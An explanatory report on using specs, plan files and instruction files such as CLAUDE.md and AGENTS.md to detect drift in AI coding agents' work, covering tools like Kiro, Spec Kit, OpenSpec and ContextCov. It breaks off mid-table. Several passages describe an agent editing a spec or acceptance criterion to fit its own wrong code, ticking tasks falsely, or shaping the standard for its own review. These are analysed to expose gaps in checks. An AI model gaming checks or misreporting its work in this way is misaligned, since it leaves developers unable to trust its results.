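# Specification files, plan documents and agent instruction files as reference points for detecting drift

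## Specifications, plans and instruction files, and what checking against them means

Specifications, plan documents and instruction files are text files that software developers keep in a code repository to tell an AI coding agent what to build, in what order and by which conventions. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads the repository, edits its files and runs commands and tests with little help from a person. Over a long task, the agent's work can move away from what the developer wanted, which developers call drift. Because the files record what the developer wanted, a program can compare them with the agent's work and report the differences. The reliability of such a report depends a good deal on who wrote the file, when they wrote it, and whether it was ever in the model's input.

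Much of this work now happens unattended. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can schedule its own future work, run unattended in the cloud and delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in one run. Anthropic's feature digest *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) lists a new feature that keeps Claude working toward a goal until a condition holds, and another that shows every session on one screen. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session begins with a fresh context window, which is the text available to the model as it works.

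Suppose a developer tells the agent in Monday's chat that a login session should expire after 30 minutes, and the agent writes 60. Thursday's agent no longer has that chat, so it finds 60 in the code and has no reason to doubt it, and neither does the colleague who reviews the change. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that teammates cannot review an intent that existed only in a chat, and later agents cannot read it. An instruction can also be lost within one long conversation. When the conversation outgrows the window, Claude Code replaces it with a summary and re-reads the project's main instruction file from disk, but an instruction that the developer gave only in conversation may not survive. Claude Code also keeps its own notes, but they stay on one machine, so they don't help the colleague.

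### The three kinds of file

The examples below are constructed, and all belong to one small web application with a login. A specification, or spec, sets out what the software should do:

```
Requirement 3: Session expiry
The system shall end a session after 30 minutes without activity.

Acceptance criteria
- GIVEN a user idle for 31 minutes
  WHEN she requests a page
  THEN the system shows the login page
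- GIVEN a user idle for 29 minutes
  WHEN she requests a page
  THEN the system serves it and restarts the count
```

A spec's acceptance criteria are the conditions the finished behaviour must meet. They translate into tests more directly than any other part of the spec.

A plan document lists the steps by which the agent is to do the work, often with boxes that it ticks along the way:

```
- [x] 1. Add a last_active column to the sessions table (Req. 3)
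- [x] 2. Update last_active on every request (Req. 3)
- [ ] 3. Send idle users to the login page (Req. 3)
- [ ] 4. Test the 29-minute and 31-minute cases (Req. 3)
```

An instruction file holds standing guidance for every task in the repository. An excerpt from an AGENTS.md might be:

```
- Run `npm test` before every commit.
- Never edit an old file in `migrations/`.
- Session code lives in `src/auth/session.ts`.
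- The database is PostgreSQL 16.
```

Agarwal and colleagues learned from interviews with practitioners that the agent usually drafts the spec, while the developer supplies the intent and corrects the draft. The agent usually generates the plan from the spec as well. Later checks therefore often compare the agent's work with text the agent wrote, which is a less reliable reference if nobody has read it closely. Developers write instruction files by hand or have the agent start them. Claude Code's `/init` command, for example, analyses the codebase and produces a CLAUDE.md (Anthropic's instruction file format) with the build commands and conventions it finds. Such a file should agree with the code when it is first created, but it only records what the project does, and a person still has to decide whether the project should do it.

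The files also differ in when the agent needs them. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes specs, which are relevant only to tasks that create or change a particular piece of functionality, from general context files such as AGENTS.md, which are relevant in every session. An agent typically opens a spec or plan with a tool, so the text enters the context window as tool output. Instruction files enter by another route, which matters because models rank instructions above tool output.

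### How instruction files reach the model

At launch, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the working directory and every directory above it. It joins them from the root downward, so the file closest to the working directory comes last. A CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory loads only once Claude reads, writes or edits another file there. Claude Code passes the text to the model as a user message after the system prompt, which holds the tool's own standing instructions. Anthropic describes the text as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee strict compliance. For anything that must happen every time, the company recommends a hook, a shell command that the program runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. Soldani likewise treats project files as advice, and permission rules and sandboxes as enforcement. Much of the need to check an agent's work against its instruction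 files arises because those files don't enforce anything.

AGENTS.md is the format that other tools share. It is plain Markdown with no required fields, and the Agentic AI Foundation looks after it. *CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md* (tianpan.co, 2026) counts more than 60 tools that support it. According to Anthropic's documentation in April 2026, Claude Code read CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md. Support for AGENTS.md came in version 2.1.277, released after the middle of September 2026, judging by the dates in Anthropic's changelog. By default, Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md only if the working directory and the directories above it contain no project CLAUDE.md and no CLAUDE.local.md, the file for a developer's private notes. A setting makes it read AGENTS.md as well as the CLAUDE files.

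According to tianpan.co, the convention for AGENTS.md is that the file nearest to the edited code takes precedence. Claude Code instead puts all the instruction files it finds into the context, and Anthropic warns that if two of them contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. The instructions in effect for the same repository can therefore differ between tools.

The instructions the model receives can differ even between two developers who use the same tool on the same commit. If one of them adds a CLAUDE.local.md for her own preferences, Claude Code stops reading the team's AGENTS.md for her unless she changes the setting. Claude Code also strips HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md before passing the text to the model. If a subdirectory's CLAUDE.md exceeds a size limit (40,000 characters with a 200,000-token context window), the model receives only the beginning, with a note to read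 the rest. In all of these cases, a check that only reads the file on disk would count the agent as violating an instruction that the model may never have received. Claude Code can log which instruction files it loaded, when and why, and a careful check would consult that log before reporting a violation.

### Spec-driven development

Spec-driven development means writing the spec before the code and letting the agent work from it. Software engineers have recommended writing specifications first for about five decades, but projects mostly found it too much work to keep up. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the idea returned because specs are now read by agents, which can take in plain language, so a spec no longer has to be formal and drafting one takes minutes. They found spec files in over 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all from 2025 or later.

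The tools differ mainly in their sequence of documents. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* describes four phases for Spec Kit. The developer describes what she wants and why, and the agent generates a detailed spec. She then names the technologies and constraints, and the agent generates a technical plan. The agent next breaks the spec and plan into small tasks that it can implement and test in isolation, and finally it implements them. GitHub expects the developer to check the result of every phase before the next one begins. A "constitution", a file of principles for every change, precedes the four phases. Böckeler regards it as basically a very powerful rules file, and in this report's terms it is an instruction file.

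Kiro, Amazon's development environment, produces three files for each feature. The file `requirements.md` holds user stories with acceptance criteria, `design.md` covers architecture and data models, and `tasks.md` lists the work. Each task ends with the numbers of the requirements it serves, so a later check can trace the work back to them. Kiro asks for the developer's approval between phases.

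Fission AI's OpenSpec keeps lasting specs and work in progress in separate folders. The first folder has a spec for each capability, meaning a feature or other part of the system. The second has the proposal, design, task list and spec changes for each piece of work. When the work is complete, OpenSpec merges the spec changes into the lasting specs and moves all the files for that work to an archive. It doesn't require approval at any step.

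What happens to a spec after the feature works is where the practice gets vague, and Böckeler proposed three levels to sort it out:

- Spec-first: the developer writes a spec and uses it for the task at hand.
- Spec-anchored: the team keeps the spec after the task and goes on using it as the feature evolves.
- Spec-as-source: the spec is the main source file, people edit only the spec, and the code comes out of a generator.

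When she tried the tools in September 2025, both Kiro and Spec Kit looked spec-first to her. Spec Kit, for example, created a new branch for every spec, which suggested that a spec was meant to last only as long as the change request. This has since changed a little. As Agarwal and colleagues read the documentation, Kiro teams are now supposed to update one spec per feature, and Spec Kit teams have been free to choose since June 2026.

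The level determines which drift checks make sense. Spec-first is enough for checking whether the agent has just built what the spec required, because the spec is still fresh. It is also enough for comparing the agent's steps with its plan, since a plan covers one piece of work and isn't needed afterwards. Checking an October feature in March makes sense only if the team is spec-anchored. Otherwise nobody has committed to keeping the spec current, and a mismatch between spec and code is roughly what one would expect. Piskala (2026) likewise concludes in *Spec-Driven Development* that spec-first gives no protection against drift over time, whereas spec-anchored teams derive tests from the spec that fail when the code no longer matches it.

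At the spec-as-source level, two checks remain: whether somebody edited the generated code by hand, and whether the generator translated the spec correctly. Piskala holds that regeneration eliminates drift by design. This is plausible for Simulink, because car makers already trust its certified code generators, and Piskala considers the approach practical only in fields with that kind of trust. It is much less plausible for a language model. Böckeler generated code several times from one unchanged spec in Tessl, a tool whose developers were exploring this level, and the results varied.

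Instruction files don't fit on the scale. But they stay in force for as long as the repository exists, so checking against them requires keeping them up to date, as a spec-anchored team does with its specs.

### A comparison of two things that can both be wrong

A conformance check is any procedure that compares code or an agent's actions with a reference and reports disagreements. The reference is a stated version of a specification, plan or instruction file. The file is prose that a person or an agent wrote at a particular time, and it can be wrong as easily as the code can.

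Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with session expiry. If the spec requires 30 minutes and the agent implements 60, that is implementation drift, and the code should be corrected. If the team later decides on 60 and changes the code but forgets to update the spec, that is spec decay, and the spec should be corrected. A check that compares the spec with the code reports the same mismatch in both cases.

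A check against the spec can also miss a mistake. Suppose the agent wrote 60 in the code by mistake, and then somebody, possibly the agent itself, changed the spec to 60 to match. The check would report nothing, although the code would still be wrong. It would also report nothing if the agent misunderstood the developer when it drafted the spec and then implemented that spec faithfully.

| The developer wants | Spec | Code | Check reports | What happened |
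|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 60 | disagreement | implementation drift |
| 60, after a later decision | 30 | 60 | disagreement | spec decay |
| 30 | 60, formerly 30 | 60 | nothing | an edit fitted the file to the code |
| 15 | 30 | 30 | nothing | the spec was wrong from the start |

The left column settles each case, but the check has no access to it. Piskala advises a team that finds a mismatch to fix the code if the spec is valid and to revise the spec if it was wrong or incomplete. That is sensible, but it assumes the team can tell which is true. The edit history helps somewhat because it shows which number changed last and who changed it, but it doesn't show whether anybody decided on the change. An honest update after spec decay and an edit that hides the agent's mistake can look the same, with 30 changed to 60 in one line of the spec.

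### Rules and descriptions

Some lines in these files are rules about what should be done, such as "Run `npm test` before every commit." Others are descriptions of the project, such as "The database is PostgreSQL 16." A description can be true or false, and a program can often check it against the code. An agent can follow or break a rule, but the rule itself is neither true nor false. If an agent skips the tests, the evidence is probably in the trajectory (the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and edits) rather than in the code.

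A description goes stale when the project changes and the text does not. If the team moves to another database, the line about PostgreSQL becomes a stale instruction. Rules can go stale as well, because most of them depend on a description. "Run `npm test`" works only if the project has a test script of that name. A task line in a plan contains both a rule and a description. Its text is a rule for the agent, and the tick in its box is a claim that the work is complete, which may be false. The requirements in a spec are rules for the software. They are unmet until someone writes the code, so a check that runs too early will report unfinished work as drift.

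Many lines could be read as either a description or a rule. One of Anthropic's examples of a good instruction is "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`", which tells the agent both where the handlers are and where to put the next one. A program can easily detect a handler in another folder. But as in the 30-and-60 problem, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the agent broke a rule or the team reorganised its folders without updating the description.

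Agents can also mistake a description of existing code for a specification. In Böckeler's trial of Spec Kit, the agent wrote notes on the existing classes while researching the code during planning. It later treated those notes as a specification and generated all the classes again.

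## Deriving tests and links from a specification

Requirement 3 in the login example is that a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. A program can check this by running the finished application, without relying on a person's or a language model's opinion, but somebody first has to turn the requirement into a test that fails when the application doesn't meet it.

### From a requirement to a test

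The first acceptance criterion for Requirement 3 translates almost line by line. GIVEN sets up the situation, WHEN performs the action, and THEN becomes the comparison:

```ts
// Requirement 3, criterion 1
test("31 idle minutes lead to the login page", () => {
  const app = loggedInApp();           // GIVEN a user
  app.wait(31);                        //   idle for 31 minutes
  const page = app.request("/home");   // WHEN she requests a page
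  expect(page).toBe("login");          // THEN she sees the login page
});
```

`wait` moves a simulated clock forward so that the test doesn't take 31 minutes. The application must therefore read the time from a clock that the test can move, a requirement that isn't in the spec.

Under the second criterion, when a user requests a page after 29 idle minutes, the system should serve it and restart the count. Testing the restart takes a second request, which is easy to leave out when adapting the first test by changing 31 to 29 and "login" to "home". Without that request, both tests pass even if the agent's code counts the 30 minutes from login and ignores later requests. A user who clicks something every five minutes would then lose her session after half an hour.

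Teams usually run such tests in continuous integration, a service that builds and tests every proposed change. The tests then check Requirement 3 even when an agent working on something unrelated has never opened the spec.

### Trying a general rule on many inputs

A property-based test states a rule for a whole range of inputs, and a library generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. For Requirement 3, the inputs can be lists of gaps between requests, in minutes. This version uses fast-check, a JavaScript library:

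```ts
// Requirement 3
test("a session ends after 30 idle minutes, and only then", () => {
  fc.assert(fc.property(
    fc.array(fc.integer({ min: 0, max: 120 })),
    (gaps) => {
      const app = loggedInApp();
      for (const gap of gaps) {
        app.wait(gap);
        const page = app.request("/home");
        if (gap >= 30) {
          expect(page).toBe("login");
          return;                      // the session is over
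        }
        expect(page).toBe("home");
      }
    }));
});
```

If the code counts from login, the library will soon generate a list such as 12, 25, 3. No gap reaches 30, yet the user gets the login page at her second request. The library then shrinks the list by trying smaller versions until it has a short one that still fails, perhaps 1 and 29, which makes the mistake easy to see.

The two criteria cover gaps of 29 and 31 minutes but don't specify what happens at exactly 30. Writing the rule as `gap >= 30` settles that case too. A developer who writes the rule herself will notice that she has to choose, but if an agent writes it, she may never learn that the agent made a choice.

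Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* describes how the Amazon tool automatically derives tests from a specification. Kiro writes requirements in a fixed sentence pattern called EARS, with words such as WHEN and SHALL. During the design phase, it extracts properties from those requirements and identifies which ones it can test. If the developer chooses to run the tests, Kiro generates hundreds or thousands of cases. In Kiro's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, a property test of code for storing API keys failed on its 75th iteration, and ordinary unit tests would supposedly have passed. This is a single example from the vendor, so it doesn't show how often property tests catch bugs that unit tests miss.

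### What the session tests miss

Kiro warns that passing property tests are evidence, not proof, and that a property that is too weak will pass even when the behaviour is wrong. The session property is too weak in several ways.

The test treats every request as activity, which the word "activity" in the spec allows. If the page polls the server for new messages once a minute, the session of a user who has gone home never ends, and the test still passes. The test also requests only `/home`, so it would miss an export page where the agent left out the check. And it verifies only which page comes back, so the server could show the login page and still accept the old session cookie from another program.

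Someone who thinks of these cases can write a test for each, but no test derived from the spec will reveal that the developer wanted 15 minutes.

### Links between clauses, tests and code

The comment `// Requirement 3` above each test is the simplest kind of link. When a test fails, the developer knows which clause to read. If every test has such a comment, a program can list the requirements that have no test. If the links also include code files, the program can list the requirements that an edit to `src/auth/session.ts` might affect. In Kiro, hovering over a property shows the requirement it came from and the task linked to it.

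A link is only a claim that two things belong together, so an empty test labelled "Requirement 3" would count as coverage. Moving a file can also break every link to it.

Links can still expose some failures with little effort. Agarwal and colleagues collected about 2.4 million references from spec files, task lists and commit messages to code and other documents. For OpenSpec projects, they looked up 435,401 references from tasks to code files and recorded whether the task was ticked and whether the file existed at that commit. A ticked task that names a missing file is worth checking, although the agent may have put the code elsewhere. They released these records so that others could analyse questions such as how often a named file is missing.

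### What the tools check, and when

Kiro's property tests are optional by default, and according to Kiro they run only in its desktop development environment, not in its command-line or web versions. When a property fails, the developer discusses the failure with the agent, and they change the code, the test or the requirement. These are the right options, since any of the three may be wrong. But they also mean that the developer and agent can always make the failure disappear by changing the requirement, for example from 30 to 60.

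OpenSpec's `verify` command compares the spec with the code. The release note introduced it as a way to catch drift between the plan and the result. The similarly named `validate` command can find a badly formed spec, but it doesn't make this comparison. The documentation describes it as a check for structural issues.

`verify` is a set of written instructions that the coding agent follows. In the copy of those instructions from OpenSpec, the agent reports on three things:

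- Completeness: has the agent ticked every task, and does the code cover the spec?
- Correctness: does the code implement each requirement and handle each scenario?
- Coherence: does the code follow the design and the project's existing patterns?

OpenSpec's instructions tell the agent to grade each problem as critical, a warning or a suggestion. If the change has only a task list, the agent is told to check task completion, skip the other checks and note what it skipped. It is then mostly counting tasks that it or another agent has already marked complete.

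OpenSpec's default workflows don't include `verify`. According to its project page, a user has to select the expanded set to get it. Problems don't necessarily stop a change from being archived, either. Under the archive instructions, the agent should inform the user of warnings and ask for confirmation, and the sample report shows a change archived with three incomplete tasks and without the update to the lasting specs. `verify` is therefore a review on request, and its quality depends on the model. One tool maker told Agarwal and colleagues about a verify command that worked roughly half the time.

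Spec Kit's consistency analysis compares the spec, the plan and the task list with one another. It can find a requirement that no task serves before implementation starts, but agreement among the documents is not evidence about the code. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the user requests verification for each change in both Spec Kit and OpenSpec. Spec Kit's files also contain many checklists, but Böckeler points out that a model interprets them, so there is no guarantee that it will follow them.

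### What projects keep in their spec files

How much these checks can do depends on what people write in their specs and whether they keep them. In 2026, Agarwal and colleagues studied this by interviewing 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a spec tool, and analysing 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of them relevant to the practice. They also collected 470,795 spec files from public GitHub repositories, plus a separate set for Kiro, whose files have different names.

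A corpus like that mixes maintained projects with homework, copied templates and one-off experiments, so they narrowed it to 266 repositories that each had at least ten stars, a recognised open-source licence and at least ten commits to their specs. OpenSpec and Spec Kit account for 89% of the files in this sample, so the figures below mostly describe projects that use those two tools.

To study content, the researchers had a language model read 1,000 of the documents and quote a passage to support each label. They estimate that 77.6% of the specs describe how to build the software as well as what it should do. In 58.2%, this implementation detail fills a section or more. Nearly all the quotations matched the documents, so the model rarely invented text, but it may still have mislabeled some passages.

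The guidance for both OpenSpec and Spec Kit is to keep this material out of the spec, but some interviewees added detail where they didn't trust the agent with a complex task. Others wrote down things the agent couldn't have inferred, such as the error codes of an internal API.

Three quarters of the specs with implementation detail name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. Suppose the session spec adds that `touchSession()` updates the `last_active` column, and a developer then renames the function. The application still meets Requirement 3, but the spec is now wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that detailed specs decay sooner, because the more such names a spec contains, the more often ordinary restructuring will make part of it wrong. This seems right, but they didn't measure decay, and none of their interviewees mentioned the problem. A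 program can, however, check whether `touchSession` still exists much more easily than it can establish what counts as activity.

Of the spec files, 81.5% have a single recorded commit, but this doesn't show that people abandoned them after writing them. The commit histories don't follow renames, and OpenSpec moves every completed change to a new folder, so the count omits all the commits before the move. Besides, nobody is supposed to revise an archived change. Archived changes outnumber OpenSpec's lasting specs by almost three to one, and 95.4% of them have one commit. Among the lasting specs, 47.4% have one commit and 30.2% have three or more.

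Even the 47.4% isn't a rate of decay, because a spec for a feature that never changed doesn't need a second commit, and a second commit may only fix a typo. The researchers write that measuring decay would require finding cases where the behaviour changed and the spec did not.

In the study's coding, 14 of the 21 interview participants raised divergence between spec and code. Eight described agents departing from the spec during implementation, and seven described specs that later changes had made outdated. The participants were volunteers with a strong interest in the practice, so the numbers don't measure how common drift is elsewhere. Reactions differed with the kind of drift. Reddit posters who saw an agent depart from the spec blamed their own instructions or the model, and added more of their conventions to instruction files. Interviewees with outdated specs blamed gaps and missing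 links in the specs, and either put less in them or linked them more closely to each other.

### Why most checks come at the end of a change

Most of the checks between spec and code that participants in the study described happen when a change is complete. Checking takes the least effort then because the agent has the spec and the new code in its context, only one spec is involved, and the workflow has a step, such as archiving, to which a tool can attach the check.

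The check is harder three months later. In January, another agent might add a "remember me" box that keeps a session open for 14 days. The code matches the spec for that change, but Requirement 3, from October, no longer holds for anyone who ticks the box. A check against only the January spec won't detect this, so somebody would have to find every older spec that the change affects. One interviewee told Agarwal and colleagues that a small change "might be related to 10 other features". Urgent fixes often have no spec at all, which leaves a completion check with nothing to compare the code against.

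Interviewees who wanted to catch this kind of decay built their own checks, such as scheduled agent reviews, and found them costly. The researchers did not establish whether any tool in their sample rechecks specs against code after a change is complete.

Tests are a partial exception, because they stay in the repository and run on every later change. The October tests might catch the January problem, but only if `loggedInApp()` ticks the new box, and whoever wrote that helper didn't know about the box.

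### The Spec Growth Engine

*The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) proposes a tool that compares spec and code on every commit and rejects the commit if they disagree. Each part of the system has one SPEC.md file, which lists the guarantees it provides to other parts, its acceptance criteria, the parts it depends on and the code files that belong to it. The tool reads the import statements in the code to determine which parts actually use which.

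The program blocks a merge if a code file belongs to no spec, or if one part uses another without declaring it. It also blocks a merge if code uses another part's internal files or depends on a part that has no stated guarantees. The program calls no language model, so the same commit always gets the same result.

The program's checks are much narrower than Grabowski's claim that spec and code "are always aligned, or the commit does not land". If the agent writes 60 where the spec requires 30, the imports stay the same and every file still has an owner, so no blocking error applies. In this first design, promised behaviour without a test produces only a warning.

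*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes the working program, which is stricter about tests. A part can be marked "verified" only if the program has itself recorded passing tests for the acceptance criteria, and any later change voids the record. This would catch the wrong timeout if somebody has written a decent test for the 31-minute criterion.

The program also compares each spec with the last accepted version. If an agent rewords a promise that other parts rely on, the program treats this as a breaking change, because it can't distinguish a new wording from a new meaning. The part with the reworded promise then can't be marked as verified until a person accepts the change. If the project allows it, a reviewing model can accept a narrow class of these changes instead. The program accepts changes to acceptance criteria automatically once its other checks pass, and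 lists them for a person to read afterwards. So an agent could apparently change 31 to 61 in the criterion, adjust the test and the code to match, and pass the gate, unless the 30 minutes also appear among the promises.

Neither paper contains a controlled evaluation. The first uses a shop checkout as an example. The second follows one small number-guessing game, which a person built with help from models and agents then built twice more from the same goal. There is no comparison with a project that lacks the gate, and no count of the drift the gate catches or misses.

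After the first round of coding, the game passed 43 tests and the gate reported no errors or warnings. A language model then compared the project with its written goal and found three gaps. The goal required the game to keep nothing between runs and never use the network, but no test would have failed if it had broken either requirement. The third gap was behaviour that the goal described but the spec left out. After a revision, 46 tests passed, but the model found that none of them checked that the secret number varied, so a game with the same number every time would have passed.

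### One misunderstanding in the spec, the code and the tests

A test is of little use if it contains the same mistake as the code. Suppose a developer asks an agent to log users out after half an hour. She means half an hour of inactivity, but the agent takes it to mean half an hour after login. It writes this into the spec, implements it, and derives a property test from the spec. The property-testing library tries a thousand random sequences of requests, and all of them pass. Every clause has its link, so a verify command reports no problems.

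Agarwal and colleagues warn about this case, in which one agent writes the spec, the code and the tests. It is common, since agents usually draft the specs too. Kiro presents random inputs as a way to avoid the biases of whoever writes the tests. They do avoid bias in the choice of inputs, but they don't correct a misreading of the requirement, because the rule being tested still comes from somebody's reading of it.

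The most direct remedy is for a person to write or approve the acceptance criteria, even if agents produce everything else. The developer would read "GIVEN a user who logged in 31 minutes ago" and probably see what had gone wrong, and a handful of criteria is far less to read than a whole spec. The study's coding of its interviews offers weak support for this. Eleven interviewees based verification on criteria or tests that people had set or checked, and two of them called verification hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. Developers who worry less about verification may simply be more trusting, and the researchers say they can't show that these practices prevented defects. They propose comparing criteria that people wrote, criteria that people reviewed and criteria that nobody reviewed, by the number of defects the resulting tests miss.

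Another proposal is to separate specification, implementation and review. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using a different context for each, and one of their interviewees insisted that an agent must never review its own code. In Grabowski's program, one model call drafts the spec, an agent writes the code, and another call reviews the result without seeing the coding agent's account of its work. The example used the same model for all three steps, which Grabowski acknowledges as a limitation. The reviewer still found the missing tests, so a separate review evidently helps catch omissions.

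It may not help with a misunderstanding. The person who started the game project typed in three behaviours, two statements that must always hold and one exclusion. A planning model expanded these to twelve behaviours, ten statements and eight exclusions, and the person kept the longer version, which became the standard for every later review. If the expansion had misrepresented what the person wanted, the coder and the reviewer would both have worked from the same mistake.

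Another approach is to check the requirements before any code exists. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* argues that with a vague spec, the code can compile and pass its tests while still behaving differently from what the developer intended. Such an analysis could well flag "log people out after half an hour" as ambiguous. But it has to be run on the developer's own words, because once the agent has rewritten them as "30 minutes after login", the ambiguity is no longer in the text.

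Finally, somebody can check the software by using it. In one of Grabowski's runs, the agent played the finished game through a pipe, one line at a time, and found a deadlock that none of its tests had caught. An agent that believes sessions should end half an hour after login would not find it odd to be logged out then, but the developer would, probably on her first afternoon using the application.

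## Turning instruction-file rules into automatic checks

Even thorough tests of Requirement 3 won't show whether the agent ran `npm install` in a project that forbids it or rewrote an old database migration. Rules against such actions belong in the instruction file, and they concern how the agent works and writes code rather than what the application does. To check them automatically, someone has to define what counts as breaking each rule and write a program that looks for it.

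### What instruction files contain

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports an October 2026 census of 22,854 GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars, recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the root folder. Language models split those files into 341,852 statements, each with one claim or instruction, and classified them. In the average repository, 52.6% of the statements are rules, 29.8% descriptions and 17.6% references, such as a bare command or a pointer to another document.

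These shares are less precise than their decimals imply. Zarzycki classified 60 statements before looking at the models' answers. Excluding references, Zarzycki and the models agreed on whether a statement was a rule or a description in 82–83% of cases. But Zarzycki rarely labeled anything a reference, because a list of commands with comments can also be read as a rule about which commands to use. If such lists count as rules, the share of rules is higher than 52.6%.

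The models classified only 3.5% of the instructions as vague, which is encouraging for automatic checking. Conditions on the rules make checking harder. More than half of the repositories have at least one rule that applies only at a certain point in the work, and more than half have at least one rule with an exception. No reason is given for 74.0% of the instructions, though a reason might have helped to settle unclear cases.

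### Rules and the evidence they need

The lines below could stand in the AGENTS.md of the login application. They belong to four kinds, which differ in what a check can read:

| Line in AGENTS.md | Kind | What a check can read |
|---|---|---|
| Install packages with `npm ci`, never `npm install`. | command | each command before it runs |
| Use `async`/`await` instead of `then`. | code pattern | the syntax of each source file |
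| `src/ui/` must not import from `src/db/`. | module boundary | the imports between files |
| Error messages should help the user. | principle | the code, but somebody has to judge it |

Two rules from the earlier sample file are harder to check. "Run `npm test` before every commit" is about commands, but a program that looks at one command at a time can't check it, because `git commit` alone doesn't show whether the tests ran first. To check "Never edit an old file in `migrations/`", a program has to compare the files before and after the agent's work.

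Such programs cannot check much of what projects ask of contributors. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, had Claude Opus 5 extract 1,759 rules from the contributor documentation of twelve open-source projects. Most of this documentation addresses human contributors, though three of the projects also had usable rules in a file for agents. Of the 1,759 rules, 989 concerned something that an agent's run leaves behind and a program can inspect. The researchers dropped 166 of these that were only recommendations and turned the remaining 823 into checks. They excluded rules that need judgement by leaving out any rule whose violation nobody could describe without a word like "reasonably" or "appropriate".

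Of the 823 checks, 684 use only the final files or the commit message, 66 compare two states of the repository, and just 73 need a record of what the agent did. But in runs where the agent fixed its assigned bug, about half of the violations happened during the work, so a check of only the finished patch would have missed them.

### How ContextCov derives its checks

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a program that derives checks from an instruction file without a person writing them. A language model interprets the rules and writes most of the checks as short Python programs. The first version of the paper used gpt-5.2-chat for this. Sharma illustrates the difficulty with a file like this one:

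```
# Backend
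## Testing
- Use pytest
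## Database
- Use SQLAlchemy
```

A program that reads an instruction file line by line might apply the rule "Use pytest" to the JavaScript front end as well as the backend, because the line doesn't mention either one. A person would see at once that the rule, which names a Python test tool, is about testing the backend.

ContextCov therefore first parses the Markdown into a tree, with headings as branches and each bullet, paragraph or code block as a leaf. For every leaf it records the headings above it, in this case Backend and Testing. The language model then rewrites the line as a rule that makes sense alone: "For backend testing, use the pytest framework for all unit and integration tests." The model takes the scope from the headings but adds the word "all" itself, and whoever wrote "Use pytest" may have meant only new tests.

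Next, the model decides which of four kinds of check the rule needs, and a specialised prompt for that kind produces it. Sharma takes examples from the instruction file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor:

- For a rule about commands, ContextCov places a small wrapper with the same name as the real program where the shell will find it first. The wrapper runs the check on the command's arguments and environment. If the check fails, it prints the rule as an error message and stops the command. Otherwise it starts the real program. VS Code forbids `npm run compile`, so an agent that tries it gets the rule back instead.
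- For a code pattern, ContextCov parses the source files into syntax trees and searches them for the forbidden construction, such as needless parentheses around the single parameter of an arrow function. Unlike a text search, this isn't confused by the same characters in a comment.
- For a module boundary, it works from the import statements, as Grabowski's Spec Growth Engine does, and looks for a forbidden connection or a cycle.
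- For a principle, it gives a model judge the rule, the code and some surrounding context. VS Code's components, for example, must not use each other's storage keys. Because the judge may be wrong, its verdicts produce only warnings.

The paper doesn't show the check for "Use pytest". As a command check, it might look roughly like this:

```python
def check(cmd, args, env):
    in_backend = "/backend" in env["PWD"]
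    if in_backend and cmd == "python" and args[:2] == ["-m", "unittest"]:
        return "block"
    return "allow"
```

`unittest` is Python's built-in test tool. If an agent runs it inside the backend folder, the check returns an error message and the agent can switch to pytest. But the check looks only at the current folder, so it misses `python -m unittest discover backend` when the agent runs that from the project's root folder. A code-pattern check could instead flag every backend test that imports `unittest`. That would catch more, but it would also flag tests that run under pytest and use only `unittest.mock`, which is common and harmless.

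ContextCov stores each check in a JSON file with the rule's original wording, so developers can read, change or disable it. It gives each rule an identifier computed from its headings and text. If somebody rewrites the Database section, a rule elsewhere such as "Use pytest" keeps its identifier and check, and only the database rules go through the model again. Moving a rule under another heading changes its identifier, so ContextCov derives a new check.

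Updating a check only when its line in the instruction file changes saves work, but it misses changes in the code. If the team renames the folder `backend` to `server`, the line "Use pytest" stays the same, so the check still looks for `backend` and never blocks anything again.

### Strict readings of unclear rules

When a rule is unclear, ContextCov takes the strict reading. Given "Use pnpm", for example, it blocks npm, yarn and bun throughout the repository, even if the developer meant the rule for only one folder.

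Sharma expects this to cause false alarms but considers them less harmful than missed violations. A developer who knows the context can override a false alarm or make the rule more precise, whereas a missed violation stays in the code. The generated check also shows the developer how the model interpreted her rule, which she can't see when the agent only reads the file.

That argument is fair if a developer is there to look. An agent that works overnight has nobody to override the block, so it may waste time on a detour or skip a step it needed. Sharma suggests that the agent could then propose a correction to the instruction file, but this would let it influence the standard for its own work. Reading the checks in advance is also more work than it sounds. ContextCov produced an average of 64 checks per repository in its first evaluation. The checks by Dang and colleagues average 43 lines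 of code, and 64 checks of that length would total about 2,750 lines.

### What the evaluation found

In the first version of the paper, Sharma ran ContextCov on 723 popular repositories and obtained 46,316 checks: 13,183 for code patterns, 12,080 for commands, 9,111 for module boundaries and 11,942 for principles. The checks for principles, about a quarter of the total, depended on a model judge. The other 34,374 were generated programs, and all but one were valid Python, which shows that they can run but not that they check the right thing.

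About 30% of the generated programs reported a violation in the existing code, compared with 3% of the checks for principles. The programs may have been too strict, or the judge too lenient, but this first evaluation didn't show which. It is also unclear what 3,768 command checks reported in repositories where no agent was running commands.

In the revised version, Sharma tested the tool with agents on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 tasks from twelve mostly Python repositories. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported bug, and hidden tests check the fix. ContextCov derived 788 checks for the experiment. One group of runs relied only on the instruction file in the prompt. In another, a critic model reviewed the agent's work for violations. In the third, ContextCov's checks gave the agent feedback as it worked.

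| | Tasks in compliance | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file in the prompt only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
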